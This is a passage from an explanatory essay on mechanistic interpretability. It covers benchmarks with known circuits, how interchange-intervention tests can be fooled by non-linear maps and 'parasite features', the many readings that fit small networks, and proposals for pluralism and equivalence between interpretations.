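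Other methods had mixed results. Some transistors' activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording display was directly related to that brightness. They also analyzed which regions' activity predicted activity in other regions. This analysis correctly showed that the registers, where the chip holds numbers, influence the accumulator, where it collects results, but it missed the obvious influence in the other direction. An analysis of all the transistors together picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. None of the methods revealed what a student of electronics would learn, that transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of an arithmetic unit.

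The lesions correctly established relevance but failed to show roles, partly because starting a game involves so many operations at once. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, and that someone who already suspected an adder might have found it. The study is therefore evidence against inferring a role from a list of broken behaviours, but it didn't include the interventions that test a stated role, such as swapping one number for another inside the chip and checking whether the sum changes to match.

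### Networks compiled from programs

Researchers can now build transformers whose parts have known roles too. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights. It works out which steps depend on which and what values each can take, then turns each step into a part of the network. Steps that transform a value at one position become small groups of neurons, and steps that move information between positions become attention heads. Tracr then places the parts in layers in the right order and fills in the weights.

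One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "x a c x" it outputs 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. In the compiled network, a layer of neurons marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. These descriptions of what each part does are true by construction, so anyone can check a method's conclusions against them.

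Compiled networks, however, are unusually easy to study, because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own dimension. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trained more realistic networks to match the compiled ones. During training, it swapped activations between inputs. A network was penalised if swapping a part assigned to a program step didn't have the same effect as swapping that step's value in the program. It was also penalised if swapping any other part changed the answer. Without this second penalty, networks passed the swap tests on the assigned parts even though other parts also affected the output.

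They then ran five automated circuit-finding methods on sixteen of these networks and checked how well each identified the true connections. The most reliable were ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and a method that estimates the effects of interventions from gradients averaged over several steps. A cruder gradient method did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, scoring better in about 74% of random pairings of their results. Earlier comparisons, which hadn't separated these two methods, relied largely on circuits that people had found by hand, such as the one for indirect objects. Those circuits may be wrong, so a method could score worse for finding the true connections.

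The networks are very small and each runs only one program, so success on them doesn't guarantee success on a language model. The scores also measure only whether a method finds the right connections. A method could get a perfect score without identifying any subtask, because the subtask labels come from the program, not the method.

Even here, which parts count as the true circuit depends somewhat on the intervention. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing activations with averages had an effect only in parts of the intended circuit, but replacing them with zeros had an effect in other parts too. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zeros are an unreliable test. Because they trained the networks until every swap on held-out examples gave the intended result, the benchmark can't show whether passing swap tests is enough for a part to perform a subtask.

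## Whether more than one reading can fit the same network

Several readings of the same network can often pass a swap test, including some absurd ones. Passing is therefore weaker evidence for a reading than it would be if only one could pass.

Philosophers noticed a similar problem long before interpretability research began. Putnam argued that a rock runs every simple program. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle similarly says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because the wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as the program. Geiger and colleagues trace these "triviality arguments" further back, to Ian Hinckfuss. If the arguments work, almost everything runs almost every program, and we learn nothing about an object by naming a program it runs.

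Chalmers replied that, to run a program, an object must also respond to changes in its parts as the program would. Interchange interventions test this condition. But they need a translation between activations and the algorithm's variables, and the problem returns if any translation is allowed.

### A translation that does the comparing

Suppose the hidden layer of a network for the comparison task only copies the four digits, and later layers somehow work out the right answer from the copies. The hidden layer doesn't compare anything, but we can still redescribe its copies of the first pair as follows.

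| Copies of the first pair | New coordinates |
|---|---|
| (0,0) | match, 0 |
| (1,1) | match, 1 |
| (1,0) | differ, 0 |
| (0,1) | differ, 1 |

The second new coordinate is the second digit, and the redescription loses no information. If the base is (1,0,1,1) and the source is (0,0,0,1), we replace the base's "differ" with the source's "match" and keep the base's second digit, 0. Translating (match, 0) back gives (0,0), so the later layers receive (0,0,1,1) and output "same", as the three-step algorithm predicts. The output matches the algorithm's prediction for all 256 combinations of base and source.

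The new coordinate therefore gets a perfect score for checking the first pair, although the comparison happens in our translation, not in the layer. A rotation couldn't produce this coordinate, because no weighted sum of two digits depends only on whether they match.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that the trick is general. If a translation can be any one-to-one function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm fits any network that meets five conditions:

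1. We could list the possible inputs one after another, as we could with pieces of text, even if the list never ended.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs always give a layer different activations.
3. For each layer and each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces that output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

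Under the second condition, every input has its own point in activation space, so a complicated enough translation can attach any label to each input. Under the third, the translation can turn any new combination of labels into activations that produce the answer we want. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, because the translation requires perfect information about the network.

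These conditions are fairly realistic for language models. A transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second one, provided its activations are exact real numbers. The worked network doesn't meet it, because H₁ and H₂ are both 0 on (0,0) and on (1,1). The network that adds up all four digits doesn't meet it either, and no translation of its hidden layer, however complicated, can recover whether the first pair matches. We can therefore still rule out a reading if the network discards information that the reading requires.

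The proof shows only that a suitable translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn some. In a network trained on the comparison task, rotations work well only in the first layer, but non-linear maps matched the three-step algorithm almost perfectly in every layer. A match found with non-linear maps therefore gives no evidence about where the network compares the pairs. These maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

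The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like those about Mary and John, and a simple algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the second part of the sentence starts with the first or second of the two names. The algorithm then outputs the other name. On Pythia models with random weights, non-linear maps reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, although these models can't do the task and so don't meet the theorem's fifth condition. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the largest maps fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once training had finished.

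The non-linear maps had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the maps' training data. On the comparison task, accuracy for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were still too small.

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues point out that this assumes networks store information linearly, and some don't. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a series of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction stores the symbol and its size stores the symbol's position in the series. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, so the restriction might matter little in practice. The bigger problem is that linear maps can create false matches too.

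### The neuron that does nothing

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about English grammar. A competent language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". Some direction in one of the model's layers controls this choice. The thought experiment then adds one neuron to that layer, with an activation of −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. Because the neuron has no outgoing connections, the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

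A rotation can make a false claim look true, such as the claim that the model picks the verb by gender, with "is" for men and "are" for women. Suppose a singular subject gives −0.5 on the number direction, and the model writes "are" when the value is above 0. We rotate the gender neuron and the number direction by 45 degrees to get the new coordinates (gender + number)/√2 and (gender − number)/√2. We then swap only the first.

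| | Gender neuron | Number direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The two sentences differ only in gender, but half of that difference ends up on the number direction when we rotate back. Sutter and colleagues call the swapped coordinate a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

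For any linear map, swapping one coordinate changes the activations to

h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w,

where r is the direction along which the swap measures the difference between source and base, and w is the direction along which it changes the activations. A rotation has to use the same direction for both. Other linear maps can use different ones, and they can also magnify the difference.

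Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists if it can magnify the difference by a suitable factor. The factor must be large enough that a swap between classes changes the output, and small enough that a swap within a class doesn't. Suppose each sentence is within 0.05 of −1 or 1 on the gender direction. Sentences are then at least 1.9 apart if their genders differ and at most 0.1 apart if they match. If changing the verb takes a shift of between 1 and 6 along the number direction, a factor of 4 works, because it produces shifts of at least 7.6 between genders and at most 0.4 within one. They prove a similar result for rotations, but under stricter conditions, because a rotation can transfer at most half of the difference from one direction to another at right angles to it.

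### Parasites in real models

Real models often represent things that a particular task doesn't need, even when researchers haven't added neurons to them. To look for parasites in these models, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole layer and then applies an arbitrary invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates. Sutter and colleagues then swapped one of those two coordinates.

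They first trained the maps to make gender control the verb in Pythia-1b. The swaps strongly affected the verb across the model's layers, and did so more consistently than rotations alone. This parasitic reading is easy to detect because the proposed rule gives wrong predictions when we don't intervene on the model. For example, the model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is", contrary to the rule.

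The second experiment is more worrying because researchers have taken its proposed rule seriously. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a natural guess is that it carries the one, as children learn to. The test uses 27 + 64 as the base, which needs a carry, and 18 + 11 as the source, which doesn't. If the guess is right, removing the carry from the base should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searching with rotations didn't find a coordinate that reliably produced this change, but searching with the more flexible maps did.

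Three checks suggest that this coordinate is a parasite:

- Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map had found. Accuracy at addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions.
- They moved sums around in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the answer changed. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In a similar test of real agreement between subject and verb, the singular and plural sentences lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.
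- They trained new maps to change the answer by other amounts when the carry changed. For every amount from 1 to 9, accuracy was at least 96.6%.

The last check is the most convincing, because the method also finds a part that adds 7 when there is a carry, and nobody thinks the model contains one. The method's success with 10 is therefore very weak evidence that the model has a part that adds 10. The removal test is less convincing, because other parts of the model may have compensated. None of the checks shows that the model doesn't carry the one, since it might store the carry in a way that linear maps can't find.

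It is also hard to say exactly what makes a feature parasitic. The definition requires the two directions to be "causally independent", which Sutter and colleagues admit is difficult to define inside a network. We can rely on our knowledge of English for gender and number, but a carry and a tens digit are related, so for them we have to rely on checks like these.

### An earlier dispute about subspaces

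Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described what they called an interpretability illusion, which is closely related to parasite features. It also needs two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on later layers. The other is dormant, meaning it hardly varies on ordinary inputs, but it would change the output if activated. Swapping activations along a mixture of the two activates the dormant direction, so the swap has the predicted effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

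Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a swap isn't faulty just because it involves a direction with no effect. The worked network supports this. Its later neurons receive only H₁ + H₂, so the difference H₁ − H₂ has no effect on them. But H₁ equals half the sum plus half the difference, so a ban on swaps that involve ineffective directions would rule out swapping H₁, an ordinary neuron that affects the later ones.

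According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), Wu and colleagues also argued that an explanation found in this way still lets us predict and control the model. That is a good defence if we want control, since someone could use the gender map to change the verb. But it would not show that the model chooses verbs by gender.

Parasite features are harder to detect than Makelov's illusions because neither direction has to be ineffective or dormant. The number direction is active whenever a sentence has a plural subject. A swap may therefore produce activations that also occur on other sentences, so a search for abnormal activations could miss it.

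### Counting the readings of a tiny network

Sutter and colleagues found their false matches in real models by optimising a translation. Méloux and colleagues instead used exhaustive search to find out how many readings a network allows. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when the two digits differ. H₁ and H₂ perform the same check on the first pair.

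Readings multiplied in four ways:

- *Circuits.* The network contained 85 different subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own.
- *Interpretations of a circuit.* Each of these had an average of 535.8 consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates, which makes about 45,500 labelled circuits in total.
- *Algorithms.* Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms with interchange interventions, and both got perfect scores.
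- *Locations.* The two algorithms had 159 perfect matches between them, because each could match in several places.

XOR has at least two natural algorithms. One, which H₁ and H₂ follow, checks for "the first digit but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and outputs 1 if either holds. The other, which G₁ and G₂ follow, checks whether at least one digit is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the former is true. H₁ and H₂ can't fit this second algorithm under any translation, because they are both 0 on (0,0) and (1,1), and the algorithm has to distinguish these inputs. So a network doesn't automatically fit every sensible algorithm, though the trained network did fit both of the algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tried.

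Larger networks allowed more readings. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, but the number stopped falling at about four gates. Keeping only the simplest readings still left more than one.

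These totals probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count a subnetwork as a circuit if it gives the right answers on its own, which doesn't show that the full network relies on it. They count two circuits separately even if they differ by only one unimportant connection. They also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network may compute a result in one layer and pass it on to the next. The 159 matches are better evidence of disagreement, because they had to pass intervention tests. At least some of them imply different intermediate results, and the interventions can't determine which ones the network computes.

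### Two ways to add on a clock

Different readings are less puzzling when they belong to different networks. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a small transformer does this in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The network places the numbers around circles, so each number a becomes an angle wa, and it adds the angles using identities such as

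cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on the same task use a different procedure. They called Nanda's procedure the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network starts by averaging the two points on the circle instead of multiplying.

A twelve-hour clock shows why this helps. The midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. The midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, toward 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 3 and 9, so the network can find the answer from the line, whichever side the midpoint is on.

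The method struggles with 12 + 6, because those numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every such line. In symbols, the average of the two cosines is

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2).

The first factor shrinks as a and b move towards opposite sides of the circle. Networks can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that cancels on one circle doesn't cancel on the others. But the signal from any one circle still depends on a − b in a Pizza network and not in a Clock network. Both readings predict the same answers but different activations, so researchers can tell them apart.

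Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran more than one procedure in parallel. Two readings of such a network can both be true, because they describe different parts of it.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms depends partly on how detailed the description is. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that networks of both kinds carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from partial information about it. Similarly, the networks with H₁ and G₁ compute XOR differently, but the three-step algorithm describes both.

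### Features that change when researchers retrain the tool

Sparse autoencoders raise the same question about parts instead of algorithms. Researchers hope the features they find are the network's own, but they have to choose how many to look for, and that choice affects what they find. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) note that one feature in a small autoencoder may become several more specific features in a larger one.

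Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), they report that autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between runs.

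Disagreement between two autoencoders is easier to accept when they differ in size than when they differ only in starting weights. A general feature and several specific ones can both describe a network correctly, as "furniture" and "chairs, tables and beds" can both describe the contents of a room. This explanation doesn't apply to autoencoders of the same size. Some of the features that appear in only one run may still be real and have been missed by the other, but we can't assume this of any particular feature.

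### Keeping the reading that predicts new cases

Geiger and colleagues would choose between readings by how well they predict what a system will do on new inputs or after further training.

Their circuit in which D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs shows how this helps. Suppose the second pair consists of arrows instead of digits. A system with a separate check for the second pair only has to extend that check to arrows and can reuse the rest. The circuit with D₂ has no separate check, so D₂ would need a new rule for combining digits with arrows. The three-step algorithm is therefore a poor guide to what this circuit can do with new kinds of input, even though it passes every test on the original inputs.

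There is some evidence that well-supported readings predict new behaviour. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others on models that judge whether a price lies between two numbers. Using only linear translations, researchers located the variables the models relied on, which helped them predict the models' behaviour on variants of the task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

The criterion also rules out the non-linear maps that gave random models a perfect score, since those maps failed on new names. It is less effective against parasites. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used short reviews such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". They trained a map to make the topic, food or entertainment, control whether Llama 3.1 8B called the review positive or negative. None of the test nouns or adjectives appeared in the map's training data, but the swaps still made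 the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other label.

So a reading has to predict the results of different kinds of tests, as well as those of the same kind of swap on new inputs. If the topic of a review determined its sentiment, the model's ordinary answers would follow the topic. If Llama needed the two dimensions for carrying, removing them should have harmed its addition. The parasite readings fail these tests because they correctly describe the effect of one intervention and very little else.

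### Several readings for several purposes

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the real level. Similarly, one way of dividing up a network may be best for controlling its outputs, and another for understanding how it generalises or for detecting deception. The paper calls this view *explanatory pluralism* and suggests judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

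This is a good answer to some of the cases above. It explains why an autoencoder that splits a feature into finer ones needn't be a failure, and why someone can call a network both a Pizza network and an instance of a more general algorithm. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which similarly describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

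Pluralism doesn't help when two readings disagree about the same thing. Méloux and colleagues ruled out differences in purpose by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the standard of explanation, and they still found thousands of readings. A researcher's purpose also can't make a language model choose verbs by gender. We can accept several readings if they are compatible, or if they differ only in ways that no intervention could reveal. If they predict different results, we have to test them by experiment.

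### Treating equivalent readings as one

If many readings fit, it may be better to ask which of them are really the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This lets them test whether two models work in the same way without first saying what that way is:

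1. Make a variant of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one model's activations into another's.
3. Count how often a model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.

If each model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0. If this happens only half the time, we can't tell the models apart by their activations, and the score is 1.

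Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six programs for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the task with Mary and John, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

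The method could save researchers a lot of work by letting them study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger equivalent one. But it relies on linear similarity, which is stricter than some readings require. H₁ and H₂ have the same activations on (0,0) and (1,1), but G₁ and G₂ don't, so no linear transformation turns the first pair's activations into the second's. So the method would tend to treat the two pairs as different, although both check whether two digits match. It also has to start from a circuit for each model, and there may be many to choose from.

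Zaghw and colleagues ask a related question about a single network: if we divide its activations into blocks and match each block with one variable of an algorithm, which changes of coordinates will preserve the match, whatever the algorithm is? They prove that these are the changes that transform each block separately, possibly followed by a reordering of the coordinates. Any change that mixes blocks breaks at least one possible match, though it may preserve others.

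For H₁ and H₂, all the rotations within the pair therefore count as one reading, provided we always swap the whole pair, which removes infinitely many apparent rivals. This also explains what went wrong with the copied digits. Turning the copies of x₁ and x₂ into "match or differ" and the second digit is harmless if we treat the two copies as one block, but it mixes them if we treat them as two. Setting the first copy to 0 then depends on the current value of the second, so it no longer sets one variable to a fixed value.

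In a small test with artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues trained eleven autoencoders, five of which reconstructed the data well enough to use. They worked out how to change one concept in a reference autoencoder and translated the change block by block into the other four. It had nearly the intended effect in all of them. The artificial data had a block structure that matched the autoencoders' design, and such a match may not hold for real networks. The theorem also assumes that the blocks are already known, so we can use it to determine which descriptions of H₁ and H₂ are equivalent, but not whether H₁ belongs in a block with H₂ or with H₃.
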